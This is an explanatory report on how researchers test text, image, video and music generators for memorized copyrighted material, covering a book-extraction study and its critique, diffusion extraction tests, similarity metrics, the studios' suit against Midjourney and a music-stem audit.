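In March 2026, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues reported in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that they had made three leading models reproduce up to 85–90% of copyrighted books. They did this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. OpenAI and Google offer fine-tuning to customers who want to adapt a model to a particular task.

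The researchers cut books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each one. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn the summaries back into the original excerpts. They tested the models on summaries from 81 other books by 47 authors, generating 100 outputs for each summary. They had left these books out of the fine-tuning, so any long match with one of them would have to come from the model's earlier training.

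The researchers scored each book by its coverage, the percentage of its words that fell within a run of at least five words that also appeared in an output. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged about 7%, and its longest match was 26 words. After fine-tuning on other books by the same author, the three models averaged 35%. When the researchers fine-tuned them on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested them on books by other authors, they averaged 49%. The longest unbroken match in a single output exceeded 460 words.

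Liu and colleagues conclude that the original training had stored these books in the weights and that fine-tuning made them accessible again. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's novels, while synthetic stories had much less effect. Llama 3.1 405B allowed another check because Meta has published versions from before and after it was trained as a chatbot. The earlier version reached 92% coverage, with matches of up to 2,680 words. Chatbot training reduced coverage to between 10% and 25%, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it back to between 50% and 80%.

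The researchers also argue that the models learned from complete books, not just from excerpts on the web. They searched two large web collections for the longest matches from each book. About 90% of the matches longer than 150 words were missing from both, but only about 13% were missing when the search ignored capitalization and punctuation, so most of these passages were available online in some form. Stronger evidence for their view is that 80 of the 81 books appear in Books3 or Library Genesis, an unauthorized online library, although this does not show which copy a developer used.

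### Cooper's objections

In September 2026 Cooper, a co-author of the two extraction studies above, published a critique of the paper's coverage figure after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about using the paper as evidence. Cooper accepts that the matches running to hundreds of words are genuine extraction and that fine-tuning can make a model output memorized text. Cooper had worked on an earlier study that used fine-tuning to obtain pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT.

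A five-word match is far shorter than the 37-word standard. Cooper gives the example of "two cups on the table", which a model could easily write without having memorized any book. If a single output contains the phrase, the method marks every occurrence of it in the book as covered. Some matches have fewer than five real words, because the program counts a contraction such as "don't" as two words.

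Generating many outputs makes chance matches more likely. A book of 120,000 words yields about 300 excerpts, and 100 outputs for each come to roughly 12 million words. The program compares this text with the entire book, so five words could match at more than a trillion pairs of positions.

High coverage is possible even when no output contains a long match. Gemini, fine-tuned on Sally Rooney's other books, reached 40.5% coverage of *Conversations with Friends*, but its longest match in a single output was 19 words. Of the 243 combinations of book and model, Cooper counted 24 with coverage between 20% and 51% and no single-output match longer than 20 words.

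Cooper's other main objection is that a model can rebuild a book's sentences from the summaries in the prompts. Each summary was about half as long as the excerpt, followed the order of its sentences and included the characters' names. Liu and colleagues deleted any run of five words that also appeared in the prompt, but a sentence rebuilt from words scattered through the summary can still remain. Cooper invents a prompt in which Frodo and his companion Sam decide one night to go down to the marsh. A model might then write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", and if the book has the same eight words, the method counts them as memorized. The released code also shows that the researchers told GPT-4o to use every sentence of the summary, in order.

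The researchers could have measured both effects with a negative control, by running the entire procedure on books published after the models' training data ended, but they did not. The closest test in the paper is the experiment with synthetic stories. After that fine-tuning, GPT-4o still covered 19.4% of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, up from 6.3%, while its longest match stayed at 18 words. In the version that Cooper reviewed, the researchers called this "near-zero extraction". Cooper objects that they cannot treat the same figure as almost nothing in a control and as nearly a fifth of a book in the main results.

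The 19.4% does not measure only false positives either, because *The Handmaid's Tale* was probably in the training data. Gemini and DeepSeek produced matches of 64 and 90 words from the book after the same synthetic fine-tuning, so some of their coverage was real memorization.

Cooper also faults the paper for not reporting its costs, a point raised privately with its authors before publication. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o outputs alone cost about $11,500, or about $140 for each of the 81 books. For that price the researchers got scattered fragments mixed with other text, and picking them out and putting them in order would require a copy of the book. This weakens the paper's suggestion that such outputs could replace the originals in the market.

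### What the revised paper adds

Liu and colleagues have revised the paper since the version Cooper reviewed. The new version contains three analyses that bear on the objections and no longer describes the synthetic result as near zero, but it does not mention the critique or include a test on books published after training. It keeps the claim of 85–90%, which also appears in their abstract on the website of ICML, a major machine learning conference.

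The most useful addition is to assign each covered word to the longest match that contains it, which shows how much of the coverage comes from long matches.

| Length of match | Share of covered words, fine-tuned on Murakami and tested on other authors | Share of covered words, fine-tuned and tested on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
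| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

At the average coverage of 49%, these shares mean that matches of 50 words or more make up about 3% of a typical book in the Murakami experiments. With a 20-word minimum, the figure is about 6%. The share that would meet the 37-word standard is between the two. For models fine-tuned and tested on the same author, that share is around 1%.

A few books have much higher coverage when only long matches are counted. GPT-4o's overall coverage of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* was 92%, and matches of 50 words or more contained 69% of the book. Matches of that length contained 44% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*, also from GPT-4o, and 42% of *Sapiens* from Gemini. These results are strong evidence that the models had memorized large parts of those books. They fit the pattern in the earlier studies, in which a model retains much of a few famous books and little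 of most others.

A second analysis estimates how much coverage arises by chance. Two unrelated books covered an average of 0.9% of each other. Outputs that a fine-tuned model wrote from summaries of one book covered an average of 11.1% of a different book. Common phrases could therefore account for a noticeable part of the 35% and 49% averages, but not most of either. This control does not test for leakage from the prompt, because a summary of another book does not contain the names and events of the book being checked.

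The third analysis addresses leakage by measuring how closely each summary resembled its excerpt and checking whether closer summaries led to longer matches. The researchers found almost no relationship across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model. But they looked only at the longest match for each excerpt, whereas Cooper's objection is mainly about the many short ones. All the summaries were also detailed, so the analysis cannot show how coverage would change if the prompts gave away much less. Running the procedure on recent books would test for leakage directly, because the prompts would have the same kind of detail but the models could not have memorized the text.

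### Checklist for reading an extraction claim

1. **Which work and which model did the researchers test?** Results for *Harry Potter* do not carry over to another novel, and results for one version of a model do not carry over to the next.
2. **What is the shortest match they counted?** If it is under 50 tokens, look for the share of the result that comes from longer matches.
3. **What was in the prompt?** Ask for the full text, including any standing instructions to the model. Names, plot details and sentence order can all produce short matches.
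4. **Could the passage have come from somewhere else?** Check for quotations, lists, standard wording and excerpts on other websites.
5. **Is there a negative control?** It should use the same prompts, settings and scoring on works that the model cannot have seen.
6. **How many outputs did the researchers generate?** A passage that appears once in 10,000 tries may prove memorization, but few users will ever see it.
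7. **Did the text come out in one piece?** A percentage may describe a continuous copy or fragments that someone could assemble only with the original in hand.
8. **Did the researchers alter the model or get past its safeguards, and at what cost?** The answers affect how far the result applies to the product that customers use.
9. **If they found nothing, how hard did they look?** A few refusals from a chatbot prove little.

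## Testing image and video models for copied pictures

A copied photograph may differ slightly from the original in every pixel, so a tester can't count exact matches the way they can count the words two texts share. They need a similarity score and a cutoff, and the number of copies they find depends on both. Much of the published research is on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight model from 2022, and researchers know far less about newer generators.

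### How a diffusion model arrives at a training picture

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise that the developer has mixed into each training picture:

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

Here a is a number between 0 and 1. The picture is almost clean when a is near 1 and almost pure noise when a is near 0. Training reduces the squared error of the noise prediction. To make a new picture, the system gradually removes the predicted noise, often over about 50 steps, and the prompt influences every prediction.

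A diffusion model with the smallest possible error on its training set would only reproduce training pictures. Any training picture could be the source of a given noisy picture, so the best prediction is an average of all the training pictures, weighted by how likely each is to be the source. As the noise decreases, one training picture dominates the average, and the model outputs that picture. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that real networks usually learn a smoother approximation, which produces new pictures.

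A network copies a training picture when it has fitted that picture too closely. Different starting noise normally produces different pictures, but a memorized caption can produce the same picture repeatedly. The standard extraction test checks for this repetition.

### The extraction test

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, ran the best-known version of the test on Stable Diffusion. Their group included Nicholas Carlini, who had worked on the earlier extraction studies of language models. The test has five steps:

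1. **Choose captions.** The researchers looked for pictures that appeared many times in the training set, because models memorize these more often. They found near-duplicates with CLIP, a program that turns the content of a picture into a list of numbers, and took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures.
2. **Generate many pictures for each caption.** They made 500 per caption, or 175 million in total.
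3. **Look for clusters.** They flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 pictures were nearly identical. To avoid matching pictures that merely shared a gray background, they cut each picture into 16 tiles and used the tile that matched worst.
4. **Compare the flagged pictures with the training set.** A picture counted as extracted if its pixel distance from a training picture was at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.
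5. **Check by eye.** The researchers inspected the 1,000 most suspicious pictures themselves.

The pixel test found 94 copies. The paper reports that the visual check added 13, which would make 107, but it gives the total as 109. On either count, fewer than one caption in 3,000 led to a copy, even though the researchers had picked the captions most likely to produce one. Most of the copied pictures were photographs of a recognizable person, and 35% carried an explicit notice restricting their use.

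The figure is a lower bound because the cluster rule misses any picture that the model reproduces in fewer than 2% of attempts, and because the researchers tried only a small share of the captions. They also tested Imagen, a larger model that Google had not released, and extracted 23 pictures by prompting it with its 1,000 most duplicated training captions.

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, searched for copied objects and backgrounds as well as whole pictures. They prompted Stable Diffusion with 9,000 random captions from a set of 12 million training pictures, then compared the outputs with that set. About 170 outputs, or 1.88%, scored above 0.5 on SSCD, a program designed to recognize altered copies, and the researchers saw a significant amount of copying among them. Prompts containing "Canvas Wall Art Print" produced the same sofa about 20%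 of the time.

The 1.88% figure is not comparable with the results of Nasr and colleagues, whose pixel test would not detect a copied sofa in a new room. The figure probably understates the copying, because the 12 million pictures made up less than 0.6% of the training data. None of the outputs matched the picture whose caption was used as the prompt, so comparing each output only with that picture would have revealed no copying.

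### Why models memorize some pictures

Small training sets and long training both lead to copying. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) trained small diffusion models on parts of CIFAR-10, a public set of tiny photographs, and generated 500 pictures from each model.

| Pictures in the training set | Training steps | Copies among 500 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 483 |
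| 200 | 100,000 | 401 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 24 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 |

Bonnaire and colleagues offer a theory of when copying begins. They trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 pictures of faces and recorded when the outputs became good and when the first copies appeared. The outputs became good after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. The start of copying moved in proportion to that size:

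steps before copying begins ≈ 300 × number of training pictures

With 1,000 pictures, copying would begin after about 300,000 steps, so a developer could stop at 200,000 and have a good model that does not copy. With fewer than about 330 pictures, copying would begin before the outputs were good. The researchers also found that doubling the width of the network halved both the time needed for good outputs and the time before copying began. If the training set is large enough for the network, the network cannot memorize it however long training lasts.

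In their explanation, a network first learns broad patterns that many pictures share, and only much later the fine detail that sets each training picture apart. The delay in copying grew with the size of the training set even when the researchers ran every picture through the network at every step, so seeing each picture less often can't be the only reason that larger sets delay copying.

The factor of 300 comes from one network with four million weights, trained on small grayscale pictures, so it does not carry over to commercial models. Majhi and Bagchi's network was about the same size, and their results fit the rule only roughly. Their 1,000-picture model had begun to copy by 300,000 steps, as the rule predicts, but their 500-picture model was already copying a fifth of the time at 100,000 steps.

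In a very large training set, copying is concentrated in pictures that appear more often than the rest. Somepalli and colleagues point out that repetition has this effect only when it is uneven, since a set with 1,000 copies of every picture should produce the same model as a set with one of each, if the number of training steps is the same. In their study, Stable Diffusion's closest matches were with training pictures that appeared 34 times on average, compared with about 12 times for a random picture. Many developers therefore remove duplicates before training. However, Nasr and colleagues also extracted three pictures from Imagen that had appeared only once in its training set, so copying does not require duplication.

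Fine-tuning can make a model start copying. *From Gist to Verbatim* (2026) shows this with CogVideoX-2b, an open video model. The researchers trained an add-on for the model on a single clip, such as one of an octopus waving its tentacles. As training continued, the outputs went from loosely resembling the clip to reproducing it.

### What each similarity score misses

| Score | What it compares | Main weaknesses |
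|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | Color values at each position | Misses cropped or shifted copies, and matches unrelated pictures of plain sky |
| Copy-detection features, such as SSCD | Features that survive cropping, blurring and changes of color | Can miss a small copied part of a new picture |
| General image embeddings, such as CLIP | Overall content | Rates different pictures of the same subject as similar, and often misses copied fragments |

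Nasr and colleagues found that pixel distance gave false matches when they tested models trained on CIFAR-10. With a strict cutoff of 0.05, nearly all the matches were blue skies and green landscapes. One false match had a smaller distance (0.06) than a real copy (0.07). They solved this by comparing each distance with the output's average distance to its 50 nearest training pictures, so that an output counted as a copy only if it was unusually close to one picture.

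Somepalli and colleagues compared ten programs. One task was to find the source of an object or background that the researchers had altered and pasted into another picture. SSCD scored 67 out of 100, and CLIP scored 20. CLIP did better at finding other photographs of the same Oxford building, scoring 40 to SSCD's 30. A tester could therefore use CLIP to collect candidates from a large training set and SSCD to look for copying among them.

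A single score for the whole picture is a poor way to find copied parts. Suppose an output contains a car from one photograph and a tree from another. A distance measure that puts the output very close to both photographs must also put the two photographs close to each other, even though they have nothing in common. Somepalli and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing the list of numbers that represents each picture into chunks and using only the best-matching chunk. *TACO* (2026) notes that local copying can be hidden within an otherwise new picture.

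Outputs that reproduce most of a training picture but change part of it are even harder to test for, because a tester has to mask the changed area before comparing the two. Webster (2023) calls these outputs templates in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, and found that models produced them even when developers had removed duplicates from the training data. Webster also extracted training pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4.

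### Measuring false matches

Majhi and Bagchi argue that a similarity score is hard to interpret unless the tester knows how high scores get when nothing has been memorized. They used 61 pictures that earlier researchers had found by running reverse image searches on Stable Diffusion 1.4's outputs. Their controls were training pictures of the same kind, but ones the model had not memorized. Because the controls were also in the training set, the comparison tests for copying and cannot show whether a picture was used in training.

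A picture generated from a caption tends to look more like the caption's original picture than like random ones, even if the model has memorized nothing. For example, a caption that describes a red car tends to produce a red car. A test that treated this resemblance as a sign of copying wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 controls.

The researchers instead compared each control's outputs with the control's own source picture, which gives the range of scores that a good caption can produce without copying. For each suspect picture they then calculated

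p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (number of controls + 1)

With 300 controls, the lowest possible p-value is 1/301, or about 0.3%. The cutoff was set to keep false matches to an average of at most 5% of the flagged pictures. The test confirmed 36 of the 61 pictures when it used the typical similarity of each picture's outputs, and about 46 when it used the highest similarity, which also catches pictures that the model copies only occasionally.

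The conventional SSCD cutoff of 0.5 did reasonably well on the same data, flagging 39 of the 61 pictures and only one of the 2,365 control outputs. But a tester who uses the cutoff on another model without controls cannot know its error rate there. Pixel distance would have missed most of the copying, because only 39 of the 1,826 outputs from the memorized prompts were copies at pixel level.

### Newer image models

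Kim and No wrote in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) that nobody had yet systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, another widely used model, for memorization. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) notes that few verified examples of memorized pictures exist for SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion, so the researchers fine-tuned SDXL on 51 known pictures to create test cases.

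Results from version 1.4 may not apply to these models. Kim and No traced part of version 1.4's copying to how it handles short prompts. It pads each prompt to 77 tokens by repeating an end-of-text marker, and the repeated markers strongly influence the picture. Version 2.1 pads prompts differently, and exact copying largely disappears.

Templates remain a problem in Stable Diffusion 2. Majhi and Bagchi confirmed no copies when they compared each output with the picture belonging to its caption, but 1,184 of the 1,576 outputs copied some picture on their list of candidates. A tester who reports that a newer model no longer copies may therefore have looked only for exact copies of the wrong pictures.

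Some newer image models build a picture token by token, so a tester can give them the first tokens of a training picture and let them complete it, as with text. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) did this in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, trying 5,000 promising candidates per model and counting an output as a copy if its SSCD similarity score was at least 0.75.

Researchers extracted 698 pictures from VAR-d30, 36 from RAR-XXL and 5 from MAR-H, the largest versions of three research models. They extracted none from smaller versions, and the method did not produce any pictures from outside the training set. As with the prefix tests on books, the counts do not predict what a user would get from a written description.

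### Video models

A generated video can copy the look of a training clip, its movement or both. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, measured the two separately. For appearance, they compared every frame of the output with every frame of the training clip and kept the highest SSCD score. For movement, they compared how each part of the picture shifted from frame to frame, leaving out still scenes and simple camera pans.

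They tested open models with 500 captions from the most duplicated clips in WebVid-10M, a public training set.

| Model | Outputs with copied frames | Outputs with copied movement |
|---|---|---|
| LaVie | 20.2% | 25.3% |
| ModelScope | 18.0% | 33.1% |
| VideoCrafter2 | 3.9% | 22.7% |
| VideoCrafter1 | 3.8% | 19.3% |

These rates are for captions chosen to provoke copying, and the cutoff for frames was 0.4, lower than in the image studies above. The models are also several generations old. ModelScope reproduced still pictures too, because its developers had built it on Stable Diffusion. An examiner who searched only the video training data would miss those copies.

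Many video services also let users upload a picture for the model to animate. *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026) distinguishes between copying from the training data and copying from this reference picture. An examiner who finds Batman in a video needs to know what the user uploaded, because a match with the upload is not evidence of memorization.

### Copyrighted characters

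All of these tests look for a particular picture or clip, so they can miss new drawings that may infringe copyright in a character, such as Haviv and colleagues' pictures of Super Mario. Removing pictures of the character from the training set may not prevent such drawings. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that CommonCanvas-XL-C, a model trained only on photographs licensed under Creative Commons, still produces recognizable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader. The model may have learned the characters from photographs of toys or people in costume, since a photographer can license such a photograph without owning the character.

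To test whether a model reproduces characters, researchers write prompts that either name a character or only describe it, then judge whether the character is recognizable in the output. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) tested 14 image models this way on characters, logos and real people. In its test of the Apple logo, a detection program found a recognizable logo in 34 of 56 cases, and the models refused in only four. Logos mainly fall under trademark law, but the result suggests that few of the models had effective filters for such requests.

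Automatic detectors can overstate the number of infringing pictures. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) tested models that can describe pictures as infringement detectors. In one setup, the detector flagged 90% of the Spider-Man pictures, but only 40% of the pictures it flagged showed him. For Batman, it flagged every picture of him, and 60% of the pictures it flagged were correct. A person should therefore check the flagged pictures before anyone relies on the count.

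A recognizable character in a model's output is weak evidence of which files the developer used, as is an accurate summary of a novel. To show that a particular film was in the training set, a studio would need either an output that closely matches one of the film's frames or access to the training data.

### The studios' suit against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in a California federal court in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. Disney and Universal's complaint places Midjourney's outputs beside the studios' own pictures of the same characters. Сизов's *Midjourney* (2026) names Bart Simpson and Darth Vader among these characters and reports that Midjourney defends its training as fair use.

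A court can use the side-by-side pictures to judge whether the Darth Vader that Midjourney generates has the distinctive features of the studios' version, and the studios do not need to find a matching film frame. The pictures do not show how often ordinary users receive such results, because a claimant can choose both the prompts and which results to present.

The studios are also getting access to the training data. On 29 September 2026, a magistrate judge approved an agreed procedure for handing it over, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). Midjourney must copy all the image and video data it used to train versions 4 to 8 into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control. The studios can then search the data for their films and compare outputs with individual frames, which outside researchers cannot do for most commercial models.

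Midjourney has in turn sought evidence of the studios' own use of AI. It argues that if the studios also train AI on unlicensed works, this would show that the practice is customary in the industry. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that a magistrate judge ordered the studios to produce some of this information but refused Midjourney's broader requests.

Midjourney has also asked the court to narrow the case, citing a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limits when internet providers are liable for infringement by their users. The studios reply that the ruling still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The court has combined the Warner Bros. case with the earlier one, and the parties were still exchanging evidence at the time of the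 September order.

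## Testing music models for copied songs

A generated song can copy an existing song's recording, its melody and harmony, or its lyrics. Testers need a different method for each, since comparing the sound does little to detect a known tune played on new instruments.

Lyrics are the easiest part to compare. A tester can transcribe the singing and look for long runs of matching words, as with books. But many song generators let users type in the lyrics, and a match with typed lyrics shows only that the model sang the text in the prompt. The tester then has to check whether the output also reproduces the original music.

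### The main detectors

A spectrogram shows how much energy a sound has at each pitch from moment to moment. Two nearly identical recordings have nearly identical spectrograms, but changing the key or the speed shifts the whole pattern.

An audio embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network computes from a clip. The best-known such network is CLAP, the audio counterpart of CLIP. Its developers trained it to match sounds with written descriptions, so two clips score as similar when the same words would describe both. MERT is a similar network for music. Both respond strongly to timbre, the quality of sound that distinguishes a guitar from a piano.

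Version-identification models recognize a tune across different recordings. They learn from covers, so two performances of the same song score as similar even when the singer and instruments differ.

| Detector | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram comparison | A nearly identical recording | The same tune in another key, at another speed or on other instruments |
| General audio embeddings, such as CLAP and MERT | Clips with similar instruments and texture | A copied melody among many clips that sound alike |
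| Version-identification models, such as CLEWS | A tune in a new performance | A copied voice or timbre, and short excerpts if the model compares whole songs |
| Comparison of audio tokens | An exact continuation of a recording | Almost anything altered or shifted in time |

Batlle-Roca, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assessing Data Replication in Music Generation with Music Similarity Metrics*, tested five similarity measures on copies they made themselves. They cut between 1.5 and 15 seconds from one song and pasted the excerpt into a 30-second clip of another song in the same genre. This gave them 120,000 test clips in six genres, including heavy metal and bolero.

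CLAP and a second embedding, DEfNet, gave higher average scores even when only 1.5 seconds had been copied. A cover-song measure did the same in three genres but needed 3 seconds in the other three. A fourth measure, which compared the labels an audio classifier assigned to each clip, did not distinguish small copies from large ones, and in dub it rated clips with a copied passage as less alike than ordinary pairs of songs. The fifth measure, Fréchet Audio Distance, had this error throughout, so the researchers released only the other four, as a free tool called MiRA.

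These results are weak evidence of how well a measure can pick out one copied song. With 4,000 pairs for each genre and excerpt length, even a small shift in the average is statistically significant. The pasted excerpts were also exact copies, while a generator may change the pitch or add reverberation. MiRA leaves the cutoff to the user and recommends a control group of similar songs that were not in the model's training data.

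### The checks published with MusicLM and MusicGen

In 2023 the developers of two early text-to-music models adapted the prefix test used on language models. *MusicLM* (2023) reports that Google's researchers gave their model up to ten seconds of a training recording, as tokens, and had it generate the next five seconds. Fewer than 0.2% of the continuations matched the original exactly.

They also looked for approximate matches by comparing how often each kind of token occurred in the two passages, regardless of order. To set the cutoff, they paired outputs with the wrong recordings and chose a value at which fewer than 0.01% of these pairs matched. With this cutoff, about 1% of the training examples produced an approximate match. The closest matches were monotonous passages with few different tokens. These are weak evidence of memorization because a model can continue a simple pattern without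 having memorized it, as when it counts from 1 to 100. The researchers had no plans to release the model.

Meta's team ran a similar test on MusicGen with 20,000 training examples. According to *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (2023), a continuation counted as a partial match if at least 80% of its tokens matched the original's. The paper presents the results only as a graph. In *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models*, Epple, Shilov and colleagues (2024) describe the results as evidence of both exact and partial memorization.

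Both teams compared each output only with the recording that had supplied the prompt, so they would have missed a continuation that copied a different training song. In *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026) also point out that MusicGen's test covers only some of the ways in which a model's songs could copy protected works. They add that few developers measure memorization at all.

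### Searching the whole training set

In *Generation or Replication*, Bralios, Wichern and colleagues (2023) studied Tango, a diffusion model that generates sounds such as speech, sneezes and snoring rather than songs. They compared each output with every clip in the training set, once using spectrograms and once using CLAP, and then listened to the closest matches.

Some sounds resemble almost everything, which inflates their scores. The researchers corrected for this with 1,000 background clips from outside the training set:

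adjusted similarity = similarity − 0.5 × average similarity to the 5 closest background clips

When the researchers trained the model on only 1,000 clips, over 90% of its outputs were almost identical to a training clip. With 5,000 clips, the spectrogram and CLAP methods each flagged 178 outputs. The researchers confirmed 31 copies among those flagged by spectrogram and 28 among those flagged by CLAP, but both methods had flagged only two of these copies. Either method alone would have missed about half of the 57 copies. With the full set of about 45,000 clips, each method flagged 2,278 outputs, of which only around a dozen were possible copies.

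The full training set contained 88 groups of duplicate clips, and the researchers found no output that reproduced any of them. This differs from the results for image models, which are most likely to copy duplicated pictures.

The developers of Stable Audio, a family of music and sound models, used only CLAP to choose which outputs to listen to. In *Long-form music generation with latent diffusion* (2024), they prompted the model with the descriptions of 5,566 repeated recordings and 586 descriptions from another dataset. They listened to the 50 outputs closest to the training data and found no copies. *Stable Audio Open* (2024) reports the same result for an open-weight model after a similar check that included 11,000 random training prompts. But *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) reports reducing memorization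 in that model, which implies that the model had memorized some of its training data.

In *YuE*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested an open model of the same name that turns lyrics into complete songs. They gave it the original lyrics and 30 seconds of audio from training songs, which makes copying more likely. They then compared 1,200 training songs with 1,200 generated ones using a version-identification model, which suits songs better. The highest 1% of the similarity scores were well below those of known covers, and moderate even compared with those of songs that shared only a genre. The researchers concluded that YuE does not copy extensively, though it sometimes repeats short patterns such as drum loops.

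This comparison could miss a small number of copied songs. Pairing every training song with every generated one gives 1.44 million scores, and the top 1% contains 14,400 of them. If ten of the generated songs were copies, their scores would barely change the median or the mean. The detector also compares whole songs, so a copied chorus in an otherwise new song might not stand out.

### A worked example: the October 2026 stem audit

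*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combined several detectors with systematic listening to test the music generator MixAudio. Most of the researchers work for Neutune, the Seoul company behind MixAudio. The model produces stems, which are separate tracks for single instruments. It takes no text. For each stem, the user supplies a short recording as a prompt and can add a context, which is a mix of existing stems that the new one has to fit.

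MixAudio keeps a record of these inputs so that the company can credit their owners. The audit looked for cases where the model reproduced other training recordings from memory, since the record might not name their owners.

The researchers generated 994 stems to use as queries, half from training tracks and half from validation tracks, which the developers had kept out of training. For the training half, they reused the exact inputs from training because these were the most likely to make the model reproduce memorized music. They tested only instruments that carry melody or harmony, not bass or drums. The model does not generate vocals.

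Four programs then searched the training set for the stem most similar to each query: CLAP, MERT and two version-identification models, CLEWS and Neutune's own musicDNA. For queries from the training half, the researchers excluded the track that supplied the inputs, because the output is supposed to resemble its prompt.

The researchers set each program's cutoff at its 25th-highest score among the 497 validation queries and applied the same cutoff to the training half. This rule flags 5% of the validation stems whether or not any of them is a copy, so a flag is only a reason to listen to the stem. In a rough comparison of the two halves, musicDNA flagged 34 training stems and 25 validation stems. Widespread memorization would probably have produced a much larger gap.

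The four programs flagged 171 different stems. Three of the researchers listened to each one next to the training stem it had matched and the full recording from which the prompt came. They did not know which program had flagged it. They sorted the matches into six categories:

- **Reproduced recording:** the same music with the same sound.
- **Reproduced composition:** the same music with a different sound, where the copied part is central to the piece.
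- **Incidental copying:** the same as above, but the copied part is minor.
- **Commonplace:** a shared element that many songs use, such as a stock chord progression.
- **Unrelated:** no shared melody or chord progression.
- **Duplicate:** the output, the matched stem and the source of the prompt all sound the same.

All three listeners chose the same category for 84% of the matches. They settled the rest by majority vote, or by listening together when all three disagreed.

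The listeners found one reproduced recording, from the training half, whose owner was missing from the record. They found none in the validation half, and no reproduced compositions or incidental copying. The researchers generated the copied stem eight more times with different random starting points, and the copy appeared every time, but it never appeared when they removed the context.

Finding no copies in 497 stems is compatible with a true copying rate of up to about 0.6%, even if the detectors and listeners missed nothing.

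### What the duplicates revealed about the detectors

The other 31 confirmed matches involved recordings that were in the catalog twice, often because stems had first arrived through an intermediary and then again under a direct contract with their producer. A prompt taken from one copy led to an output that matched the other. The listeners could not tell whether the match came from the prompt or from memorized training data. In every case both copies belonged to the same rights holder, so the record already listed the right owner.

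The duplicates were still useful for testing the detectors, because each output sounded like a training recording. Including the one reproduced recording, the researchers had 32 known matches, which they also used to test the token comparisons from the MusicLM and MusicGen papers.

| Detector | Known matches found, out of 32 | Other stems flagged |
|---|---|---|
| musicDNA | 29 | 30 |
| CLEWS | 22 | 38 |
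| CLAP | 1 | 55 |
| Token comparison, MusicLM style | 1 | 33 |
| Token comparison, MusicGen style | 0 | 4 |

MERT also missed most of the matches. CLAP had done well in the tests with pasted excerpts, but those only required it to score copies higher on average than other pairs. In the audit, it had to rank the right stem above every other stem in the catalog, including many with the same instrument and a similar sound. CLAP's poor performance there makes the negative findings for Stable Audio much less informative, because Stable Audio's developers listened only to the outputs that CLAP ranked closest.

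The figures probably overstate how well musicDNA and CLEWS perform, because the listeners checked only stems that at least one of the four search programs had flagged. All the known matches were reproductions of recordings, so the comparison does not show how well either model finds a tune played on a different instrument. Neutune built both the generator and the detector that did best, and the listeners were among the paper's authors.

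Nine of the 25 stems that musicDNA flagged in the validation half were duplicates, so that half was not a clean negative control either. The duplicates ranked near the top and made the cutoff stricter than it would otherwise have been. Testers who use a held-back set as a control should first remove duplicates and keep them as a separate set of test cases.

The audit covers one model trained on a licensed catalog, and the low copying rate it found does not apply to models that generate singing. Lyrics are a very specific kind of prompt, and Modrzejewski and colleagues note that researchers have bypassed the lyric filters of both commercial and open song generators.

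### Watermarks that resurface in the output

Just as publishers can plant marker texts, record companies can mark their recordings before release and later look for the mark in a model's output. Epple and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the smallest version of MusicGen on about 5,000 ten-second clips. They trained one copy on clean clips and another on a set with half the clips marked. They then gave both models marked audio to continue and measured how well a detector could tell the two models' outputs apart. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

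| Mark | Detection score | Effect on the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Steady tone at 440 Hz | 0.78 | Clearly audible |
| Steady tone at 10 Hz | 0.71 | Below the range of human hearing |
| AudioSeal, a neural watermark | 0.49 | Hard to notice |
| AudioSeal applied 50 times | 0.71 | Heavy distortion |

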